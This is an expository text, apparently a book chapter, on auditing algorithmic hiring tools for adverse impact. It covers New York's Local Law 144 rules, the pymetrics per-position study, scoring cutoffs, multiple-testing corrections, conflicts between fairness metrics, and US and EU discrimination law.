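The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York gives an example audit in which a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the difference in selection rates is statistically significant (z = 2.6). The rules require the auditor to calculate only selection rates and impact ratios, so an audit that followed the example exactly would not mention that the difference is significant.

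### Pooling jobs and employers

An impact ratio can also mislead if the tester combines jobs that should be separate. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

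Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and each difference is statistically significant (z = 2.9). The pooled selection rates are equal because the two disparities cancel out, but group A applicants are still selected at a lower rate for job 1.

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose job 1 selects 80% of applicants from both groups and job 2 selects 20% from both. If 100 people from group A apply for job 1 and 300 for job 2, while group B does the reverse, the pooled rates are 35% and 65%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.54. An employer might then try to fix a tool that is treating the groups equally.

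The Guidelines avoid both errors by referring to the selection process "for a job". New York's rules are less clear. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) describes the required calculations as consistent with the Guidelines. In the official example, however, a vendor provides data from several employers and the auditor analyses them together. A vendor might like this method because one audit covers all its customers.

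### Four million applications to pymetrics

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined how much pooling can hide in practice. They obtained data from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tests, on 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information before publication but could not block the findings.

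Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, since a typical position received about 2,400 applications and recruiters couldn't have read them all.

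Across all applications, the tool passes the four-fifths rule. It recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached a similar conclusion from pooled data. The study also gives an aggregate ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, but that figure is an average across positions, so it is not comparable with the 0.90.

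Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant results by chance, so they also reported figures corrected for this.

| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Group's applications that went to the corrected set |
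|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

After correction, 10.6% of the tested positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figure is 29,320.

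Press coverage has confused applications with applicants. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the system discriminated against their group. The 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions, while 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Dunham also writes that the system discriminated, but the study measured adverse impact, which is not a finding of discrimination. The study's 10.6% figure excludes 974 of the vendor's 1,746 positions because they had too little data to test Black applicants' outcomes.

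In the table, 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants after correction, and only 4 did against white applicants. The overall ratio probably looked acceptable mainly because more positions had small gaps than large ones, and only partly because opposite gaps cancelled out. Bana gave Dunham a more symmetrical explanation, describing the pattern as roughly that of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced.

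Combining positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only category where the combined ratio fell below 0.8 for any group, and it had very few positions.

These disparities arose even though the games contained no overt demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before clients used it. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers found that the company had constrained the seven models they inspected during training to avoid adverse impact. A model that treats groups equally in the vendor's development data may not do so among the people who apply for a particular job, though the new study doesn't establish that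 this caused the disparities. It does show that an employer can't rely on a vendor's debiasing without testing the results.

About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total number of affected people and positions. They are probably right about the counts, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if people who stated their race performed differently from those who didn't.

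The study covers one vendor, whose games differ from CV screening. It does not examine whether the models predict job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, and it has no data on whom the employers finally hired. Its recommendation that auditors measure adverse impact for each position doesn't depend on these missing facts, because the pooled and per-position results come from the same data.

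Bommasani and colleagues also checked whether many employers rejected the same person, a harm that no impact ratio can detect. The vendor reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. About 3% would have received none if the decisions had been independent and each position had rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them received no recommendation.

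In an earlier experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections were close to independent. Bommasani and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if 939 of the pymetrics applicants had gone through all 495 available models. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But under a more realistic pattern of applications, a person would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A tool could treat every racial group equally and still reject the same individuals from every position they apply for.

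### Tools that produce scores

Many hiring tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide who advances. These tools produce no selection rate until someone chooses a cutoff, so New York's rules use a "scoring rate" instead. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes this as the rate at which people in a category score above the sample's median. The auditor calculates impact ratios from these rates as if the employer had selected the top half of applicants.

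Few employers select exactly the top half. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, and group A averages 51 out of 100 while group B averages 49. Group B's impact ratio then depends on the cutoff.

| Cutoff score | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 86% | 82% | 0.94 |
| 50 (the median) | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
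| 57 (about the top quarter) | 27% | 21% | 0.77 |
| 70 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 0.62 |

An audit under New York's rules would report a ratio of 0.85. The retail chain, which opens only the top quarter of files, would have a ratio of 0.77 with the same tool and the same applicants. A chain that raised its cutoff because it had fewer vacancies could create an adverse impact without changing the software. A lenient cutoff raises the ratio. At a cutoff of 40, the ratio is a comfortable 0.94, even though the tool rejects members of group B about a third more often than members of group A.

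In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems, criticise the median measure on these grounds. The city had first proposed comparing groups' average scores, which they consider even less reliable. In one of their theoretical examples, two groups have the same average and median, but one group's scores are more spread out. Both of the city's measures then give a perfect 1.0. But with standard deviations of 6 and 14 around an average of 50, a cutoff of 60 would select about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.2.

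They also examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that used a cutoff of 50 out of 100. They checked each of the ten models the company had trained for differences by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In 16 of these, the median and the actual cutoff led to the same conclusions under the four-fifths rule. In three, a disparity appeared at the actual cutoff but not at the median. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cutoff. In the remaining case, the ratio for Asian candidates was 0.799 at the median, which indicated adverse impact, but 0.91 at the actual cutoff.

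Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives. One is to average the impact ratio over all possible cutoffs, and the other is to calculate the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The average has a similar weakness to the median, because it includes cutoffs that the employer would never use. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average was 0.83, which also passes. The share of acceptable cutoffs did reveal the problem, since it was only 65%. Filippi and colleagues agree that a tester who knows the actual cutoff should use it.

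An employer usually knows which cutoff it will use, and New York's calculations are only a minimum, so the employer's auditor can add the ratio at that cutoff. A vendor with many customers has more difficulty because their cutoffs differ. Some pymetrics clients, for example, divided applicants into two categories, and others into three or five. The vendor could publish the ratios for a range of cutoffs and let each customer look up its own. Those ratios would still not be enough for a recruiter who reads a ranked list from the top and stops after finding ten good candidates, because the cutoff then changes with every vacancy.

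### Intersectional groups, small samples and multiple tests

Combining groups can hide disparities, just as combining jobs can. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 white men and 60 of 100 white women. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but the impact ratio for Black women is 0.67. New York's rules therefore require separate ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, using the categories in the EEO-1, a federal workforce report. The EEOC plans to eliminate that report as well, according to Ogletree Deakins.

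Testing for adverse impact by sex alone can miss adverse impact against combinations of race and sex. In the pymetrics data, only 1.75% of positions showed adverse impact against women after correction, and 0.1% showed it against men. But 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their combination of race and sex.

Each further division leaves fewer people in each group. In New York's example of a tool that selects applicants, Native American women have a ratio of 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule. But there are only 17 of them, and if the tool had selected 8 instead of 7, the ratio would have been 0.90. A z-test is also unreliable for groups this small, so statisticians generally prefer an exact test, which calculates the probability of each possible outcome directly.

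New York lets auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who run audits at the firm Eticas.ai, argue that the city should remove this exception. They say it excludes some of the people most vulnerable to bias, including Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and many intersectional groups. A group's share is also the wrong test, as it is with a developer's test data, because it ignores how many people are in the group. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may leave out a group of 1,900, but in the city's example of a scoring tool, with 168 applicants, the auditor must include a group of four.

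The Guidelines allow a tester to supplement a sample that is too small to be reliable with data from earlier years or from other places that use the tool in the same way. According to ADP TotalSource (2026), New York allows test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, though the employer must explain why. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would restrict audits to New York hiring data from the past 12 months, because the law currently lets companies use data from anywhere and any period. This would make audits more relevant to current applicants but would shrink the smallest groups further.

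Combining applicants from several employers gives a larger sample but brings back the pooling problem. The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard statistical method, partly solves this by comparing groups within each job and then combining the differences. It can detect a consistent disadvantage across 50 small shops that each have too few applicants to test separately. It would still miss the opposite disparities in the earlier two-job example, because they cancel out in any combined figure.

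Testing many groups or jobs separately creates false alarms. If a tester makes 100 comparisons at the usual 5% level and no real differences exist, about five will look significant. Comparing every group with the most selected one makes this worse, because a small group may have the highest rate through luck. New York's scoring example has 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so 13 are compared with the most selected one. Ten of the 13 ratios are below 0.8, but only the differences for white men, white women and Asian women are significant on a z-test.

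The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Bommasani and colleagues used, adjusts for the number of comparisons. The tester calculates a p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups' chances were equal, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 13 comparisons, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.05 ÷ 13, or about 0.004. The limit for the second is twice that, the limit for the third is three times that, and so on. The tester finds the last p-value within its limit and counts that result and all those before it as significant. On average, at most about 5% of the results counted as significant will be false alarms. In the city's example, the smallest p-value is about 0.009, and none of the three differences is significant after the adjustment.

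This correction suits a researcher or vendor that examines hundreds of positions to learn how common adverse impact is. It is less suitable for deciding whether a particular employer has a problem. In the pymetrics data, 54 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants before the correction but not after it. Each still has a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC could investigate the employers behind those positions.

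## Why a fairness metric is not a legal finding

An impact ratio below 0.8 can lead a regulator to investigate an employer, but a court needs much more evidence before it finds discrimination. For example, the ratio doesn't measure whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. Computer scientists have developed other fairness metrics, which compare a system's outcomes or errors across groups, and some of these account for qualifications. A company usually can't satisfy all of them, because they conflict when one group has a larger share of qualified people than another. Discrimination law rarely specifies which metric should take priority.

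### Four common metrics

Suppose the retail chain knew which applicants were qualified. Every decision by its tool would then fall into one of four categories.

| | Selected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Unqualified | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

From these counts, the chain could calculate four rates for each group:

Selection rate = (TP + FP) ÷ all applicants

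True-positive rate = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

False-positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

Demographic parity means that every group has the same selection rate. The four-fifths rule is a looser version of this. Equal true-positive rates, also called equal opportunity, mean that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in every group. Equal false-positive rates mean the same for unqualified applicants. Predictive parity means equal precision, so selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified in every group. A rejected applicant who could have done the job will probably care most about the true-positive rate, while a manager who has to work with the new staff will care more about precision.

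### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A perfect selector picks exactly those 90 people. It makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equal true-positive rates, equal false-positive rates and predictive parity. But it selects group B at half the rate of group A, which gives an impact ratio of 0.5.

To reach 0.8, the chain would have to select 48 people from group B. Only 30 are qualified, so it would have to select 18 who are unqualified. Full demographic parity would require it to select 30 unqualified people.

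| Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio for B | False-positive rate for B | Precision for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0% | 100% |
| 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 26% | 62.5% |
| 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 43% | 50% |

If the chain instead selected only 37 people from group A, the ratio would be 0.81 and everyone selected would be qualified. But it would reject 23 qualified members of group A, so that group's true-positive rate would fall to 62%, compared with 100% for group B. Either adjustment could also be unlawful in itself if the chain used group membership to make it.

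The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, the group's selection rate is

q × true-positive rate + (1 − q) × false-positive rate.

When both groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, the difference between their selection rates is therefore

(q of group A − q of group B) × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

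If a tool has equal error rates for two groups but the groups have different shares of qualified people, it will select both groups at the same rate only if its true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate. It would then select unqualified people as readily as qualified ones. Any useful tool with equal error rates for these groups will therefore violate demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates.

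An imperfect tool with equal error rates across groups can violate predictive parity, which requires that the same percentage of selected applicants be qualified in each group. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, with 60 qualified in group A and 30 in group B, and the tool selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups. It then picks 56 people from group A, of whom 48 (86%) are qualified, and 38 from group B, of whom 24 (63%) are qualified.

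A well-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Ramadan and colleagues recount that in 2016 journalists at ProPublica found its error rates differed between groups, while the developer, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Both claims can be true if recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups.

### Whether the "qualified" label is right

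All these calculations assume that 60 people in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. In practice the chain would rely on a label, such as managers' ratings of earlier staff, and the label may be wrong in the same way for a whole group. Suppose 60 people in group B can do the job, but biased ratings led the chain to label half of them unqualified. The "perfect" selector then rejects 30 capable people from group B, and its actual true-positive rate for the group is 50%. If the chain picked the 18 additional people at random from the 70 labelled unqualified, about 8 of them would be capable, and the actual precision would be about 79% instead of 62.5%.

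True-positive rates, false-positive rates and precision all depend on the label, so a biased label can make a biased tool look accurate and fair. The hospital software that used health-care costs to measure medical need had this problem. Demographic parity needs no label. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) points out that the statistical tests in EU case law don't need one either, so they can be used where nobody knows the right answer. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by the same three researchers, recommends "bias-transforming" metrics, which do not take existing inequalities as a neutral baseline, as a way to achieve equality in practice.

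But demographic parity only avoids using a doubtful label, and it treats every difference in selection rates as suspect, even those that reflect real qualifications. A company that wants to know whether a gap is legitimate still needs evidence about who can do the job. Employers find this difficult in practice. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairness-monitoring system developed with a European job platform that has over 10 million candidates. The platform's team wanted transparent criteria for when a candidate counts as qualified.

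### What a court has to decide

In an American disparate-impact case, the plaintiff first has to show that an identified practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. A large enough disparity establishes a prima facie case, and the employer then has to justify the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, emphasise that comparing selection rates helps only with the first step.

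An impact ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient even for a prima facie case. The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that the four-fifths rule had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which a low ratio was enough, others in which it wasn't because the sample was small, and others in which a ratio above 0.8 did not protect the employer. Courts more often ask for a test of statistical significance, and some also consider whether the difference matters in practice.

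According to Wachter and colleagues, someone who alleges indirect discrimination under EU law must show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it affects that group disproportionately compared with others in a similar situation. The company can reply that the protected characteristic did not cause the difference, or that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means.

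The next table sets the metrics beside these questions.

| Legal question | What a metric can contribute | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| US: Does the practice cause a disparity? | Selection rates, impact ratio, significance | Which practice and applicants to examine; how large a gap matters |
| US: Is the practice justified? | Error rates and precision, if the label is sound | Whether the job requires what the tool measures |
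| US: Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | Results of the two options side by side | Whether the alternative meets the employer's needs |
| EU: Is there a particular disadvantage? | Selection rates; each group's share of those selected and rejected | How serious the harm is and how large a gap is enough |
| EU: Who is in a comparable situation? | Nothing, because the tester must choose the groups first | Which people the practice affects and who resembles them |
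| EU: Is the aim legitimate? | Nothing | Whether the law accepts the aim |
| EU: Are the means proportionate? | How much accuracy a less harmful rule would cost | Whether the means are necessary and the harm acceptable |

The choice of comparison group can determine the result. If a court compares all applicants in the earlier example, the perfect selector disadvantages group B, because it picks 30% of group B and 60% of group A. If the court compares only qualified applicants, the selector disadvantages neither group, because it picks them all. Choosing between demographic parity and equal true-positive rates is therefore partly a legal decision about who is in a comparable situation, even if an engineer makes it by picking a function from a software library.

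### How a rule of thumb became a definition of fairness

Many software libraries include the four-fifths rule. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) argue that computer scientists have wrongly turned this part of US hiring practice into a general definition of fairness. They distinguish four meanings of "disparate impact": a body of law, the legal analysis of a case, a finding by a court or regulator, and a metric. Calculating the metric is only a small part of the legal analysis and doesn't amount to a finding.

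The history of the four-fifths rule supports their argument. The earliest reference they found is in Californian guidance from 1972, and they found no official reason for the figure of 80%. According to an account of the drafters' meeting, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters also wanted something simpler than a statistical test, which the state's enforcement staff could not have run. When federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to pick the serious ones. Disparate-impact law has since been applied in other fields without the rule. The main federal regulations on fair lending don't mention it, for example, although several software vendors apply it to finance.

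In 2015, computer scientists published a formal definition of disparate impact based on the rule. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in an earlier paper with the same title, trace how the rule's meaning changed. The Guidelines apply to employment and treat a low ratio only as evidence of disparate impact. Under the 2015 definition, a low ratio is itself disparate impact, for any favourable decision and any characteristic with two values. The definition also compares a minority with the majority, while the Guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. If an employer selects 60% of a minority and 30% of the majority, the ratio is 0.5 under the Guidelines but 2.0 under the 2015 definition, which therefore misses the disadvantage to the majority.

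Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed in February 2022 suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation for pymetrics' toolkit called the threshold a "legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false-positive rates. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, so a data scientist who looked for one there took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit. The toolkits may have changed since then.

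Courts have sometimes accepted a low ratio as enough for a prima facie case, so Watkins and Chen go too far when they call the metric largely irrelevant to a legal finding. They argue convincingly against using 0.8 as a pass mark, especially for loans or in Europe. The EU directives contain no such threshold, so a European company that reports a ratio of 0.85 has measured something relevant to indirect discrimination but has not passed a legal test.

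### The argument that fairness cannot be automated

Engineers have borrowed the wrong threshold, and Wachter and colleagues argue that nobody, including lawyers, can supply the right one for EU law. Their argument has four premises.

1. EU law leaves the main elements of discrimination to be decided case by case. Judges determine which group is disadvantaged, whom to compare it with, how large a difference counts and which evidence is relevant.
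2. The flexibility is deliberate. The directives use general terms so that national courts can take account of local conditions, such as a group's history of exclusion.
3. An automated test needs fixed answers. Someone must specify the groups, the comparison and the threshold before the software can produce a result.
4. Only courts, legislators and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to settle these questions. If developers settle them in code, they take over part of the judge's role and can choose the definitions that suit them.

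From this they conclude that software cannot decide whether a system discriminates, and should not.

The European Court of Justice has described unlawful differences in phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", and when it has relied on figures, they have varied. In one case it was enough that women made up 80% of the people a rule disadvantaged, while an Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60% would probably be too little. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal, an impact ratio of 0.89. The Court considered this difference too small, but added that a smaller difference might be enough if it persisted over a long period.

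Judges also disagree about which groups to compare. In a Danish case about extra identity checks for car loans, the Court refused to assume that a rule based on country of birth disadvantaged any ethnic group. But a Swedish court accepted that a language requirement could disadvantage anyone who wasn't Swedish, without requiring a comparison with a particular ethnic group. The Court has also rejected figures on part-time work that covered only Berlin, because the rule at issue applied throughout Germany. A company that hires through a global website would struggle to say in advance whether the right comparison is with the world's workers, the people who applied or the applicants who met the minimum requirements.

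### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues expect judges to need more statistics, because a person who never sees a job advertisement has no reason to suspect that an algorithm withheld it. They therefore propose a standard measure that companies would report and judges would interpret.

They start from two tests that they find in the case law. Let A be a protected group's share of the people who received the good outcome, and D its share of those who didn't. The first test, demographic disparity, is met when D is greater than A. The other, which they call negative dominance, is met only when the group makes up more than half of the disadvantaged people and less than half of the advantaged ones:

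Demographic disparity: D > A

Negative dominance: D > 50% > A

The demographic disparity and negative dominance tests are equivalent when the group is half the population, as women roughly are in many of the early sex discrimination cases, but they differ sharply for minorities. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees denies a bonus to all 10 Black employees. It would have to deny the bonus to all 100 white employees to avoid demographic disparity, but to only 10 of them to avoid negative dominance. Wachter and colleagues reject negative dominance because it gives smaller minorities less protection.

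Their preferred measure, conditional demographic disparity, makes the same comparison among people who share some relevant attribute R, such as the job they applied for:

Conditional demographic disparity: D > A among people with attribute R

A classic example in statistics comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, which looked like discrimination against women. The next table uses public data on six departments.

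| Department | Women's share of those admitted (A) | Women's share of those rejected (D) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 6% |
| B | 5% | 4% |
| C | 63% | 66% |
| D | 49% | 47% |
| E | 64% | 68% |
| F | 52% | 47% |
| All six together | 32% | 46% |
| Average, weighted by number of applicants | 42% | 40% |

Women made up 46% of those rejected but only 32% of those admitted, which is a demographic disparity. Within departments, the differences were mostly small, with some favoring women and others favoring men, and women did slightly better than men on a weighted average. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. The negative dominance test would not have detected even the overall gap, because women were less than half of those rejected.

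Unlike the four-fifths rule, the measure has no pass mark. A judge sees how large the difference is and decides whether it is acceptable. Wachter and colleagues compare the measure to an early warning system and leave the choice of R and any threshold to the courts.

### Objections to the argument and the measure

The choice of R can explain a disparity, but it can also hide discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the retail chain, and 80 of the men and 40 of the women have an unbroken employment history. The tool selects half of the people with unbroken histories and a tenth of those with gaps, so it picks 42 men and 26 women, an impact ratio of 0.62. If R is employment history, the chain compares only people with the same kind of history, and the disparity disappears. But if employment gaps don't predict much about how well someone does shop work, penalising them may be what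 makes the tool unlawful. The calculation can't show whether R is a legitimate reason for the difference, which is the hardest part of the legal question.

Averaging also brings back the pooling problem, because opposite disparities in two jobs can cancel out. Wachter and colleagues still recommend averaging to limit false alarms, but they would test a group on its own if there were already good reason to suspect bias against it.

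Companies also object to leaving thresholds to the courts because they have to decide whether to launch a tool long before any judge considers it, and setting no threshold is also a choice. For example, the job platform that worked with He and colleagues wanted recommended thresholds to trigger alerts. Raghavan and Kim add that developers can test more than courts can, because they have information during development that is unavailable later. They warn against training a model only to satisfy a comparison of selection rates, which a developer could game. In the earlier example, the chain could reach a ratio of 0.8 by picking 18 people from group B at random, and the ratio would be the same as if it had found 18 capable people whom the label had missed.

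These objections narrow the argument more than they refute it. A company may set its own alert threshold as long as it doesn't treat a result above that threshold as proof that the tool is lawful. Wachter and colleagues would accept this, since they want companies to detect problems automatically before launch. They reject automating the legal finding, and case law offers strong evidence for that position. Their claim that only public authorities may set thresholds is harder to apply, because courts have decided so few cases that companies must often act without guidance.

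In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues trained classifiers on three widely used datasets, including the COMPAS data, with demographic parity as a constraint. They then also assessed the results using conditional demographic disparity. The same correction method performed differently on each dataset, and they concluded that whether a system is legally fair depends on the case and its justification. They call the results preliminary, and three benchmark datasets can't show how a court would rule. Still, developers have reason not to assume that a correction which worked for one system will work for another.

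### Failing a metric lawfully and passing one unlawfully

A system can fail a fairness metric and still be lawful. Suppose the retail chain hires lorry drivers, and 60 of 100 applicants from group A but only 30 of 100 from group B hold the licence that the law requires for the job. A tool that selects exactly the licence holders has an impact ratio of 0.5. The chain can easily justify the requirement, and no alternative could lawfully drop it. Similarly, the court in the Swedish language case accepted that the language requirement could disadvantage people who weren't Swedish, but ruled for the employer because the job justified it.

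A tool can also fail a metric for a group that the law doesn't recognise. In the earlier example of a tool that selected equal shares of each race and each sex, Black women had an impact ratio of only 0.67. EU law may give them no claim, because in *Parris*, a case about age and sexual orientation, the European Court of Justice held that two characteristics combined cannot create discrimination if neither does so separately. Legal scholars have criticised the ruling, and a company may still want to correct the disparity, but the metric alone would not show that the tool broke EU law.

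A system can also pass a fairness metric and still be unlawful. This is more dangerous for a company than a lawful system that fails the metric, because the company may stop investigating after a good result. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 in each group have young children. The tool rejects all 40 mothers and selects 50 of the other 60 women. It also selects 50 men, including 20 of the 40 fathers. Men and women both have a 50% selection rate, so the tool satisfies demographic parity. But if it rejects mothers for having young children and does not reject fathers for the same reason, it treats those women worse because of their sex, which US law forbids as disparate treatment.

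In Europe, the department store Bilka used a favourable statistic to defend a pension scheme that excluded many part-time workers. Women made up only 72% of its workforce but received 81.3% of the pensions. These figures did not show who was unable to earn a pension, which was the subject of the complaint. The European Court of Justice looked instead at the workers the rule excluded. If they were mostly women, the exclusion was unlawful unless Bilka could justify it.

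## Justification, less discriminatory alternatives and the limits on correcting a model

Suppose the retail chain's CV-scoring tool has an impact ratio of 0.72 for women in the yearly test, and the gap is statistically significant. The chain can drop the tool, show that it is justified, or look for a version that disadvantages women less. It can't add points to women's scores, because a correction that treats applicants differently by sex is usually unlawful too.

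### How a company shows that a tool is justified

*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) is the leading Supreme Court case on whether a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

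Employers usually prove job-relatedness with a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the opinion in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel attacks the Guidelines, includes definitions of all three.

| Kind of validity | What the employer must show | What the retail chain could do | Main difficulty |
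|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict important parts of work behaviour or correlate significantly with them | Compare scores with later attendance, till errors or managers' ratings | It takes many workers and a trustworthy measure of performance |
| Content | The test is representative of important parts of the job | Ask applicants to run a till or handle a mock complaint | It doesn't suit tests of general traits, such as intelligence |
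| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well | Show that the tool measures conscientiousness, and that conscientious staff do better | It needs evidence for both links |

A CV-scoring model will normally need a criterion-related study, because its scores are predictions and applicants don't perform a sample of the work. The chain could score applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with the new hires' performance six months later. Scoring current staff and comparing the results with their existing ratings would be quicker, but current staff may differ from applicants. Under the Guidelines, the relationship between scores and performance should generally be statistically significant at the 5% level. A modest correlation of 0.2 reaches that level with about 100 workers.

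If the chain has hired only people who scored above 75, its study covers a narrow range of scores, and the correlation will usually be lower than among all applicants. Statisticians can adjust for this, and the Guidelines require the employer to report the adjustment. The chain also needs to justify the cutoff separately, because evidence that people who score 90 do better than people who score 50 doesn't show that someone who scores 74 can't do the job.

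Employers who skip this work may be unable to justify their tests. In 2021 the EEOC obtained relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers solely because of a test. Burrows writes that the company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and that many of the women had already done such work successfully.

### Resemblance to current staff and past hires

Vendors often train hiring models on an employer's existing records, which tend to show whom it hired and who works there now. A model trained on current employees, as the pymetrics models were, measures how closely applicants resemble those employees, which is not the same as their ability to do the job.

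Suppose the chain scores its 200 shop workers and 180 of them get more than 80 points, compared with 40% of the general public. The tool clearly detects something the staff have in common. Suppose also that managers rate 108 of the 180 high scorers and 12 of the 20 low scorers as good workers. That is 60% of each group, so the score does not help predict performance among these workers. The shared feature could be something the job requires, or it could reflect the chain having mostly recruited young men from the same few towns.

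If the chain dismisses poor workers quickly, the staff who remain will be better than average, and resembling them may be some evidence that an applicant would do the job well. The chain could check this by scoring the people it dismissed. The argument fails if they score the same as the staff who stayed.

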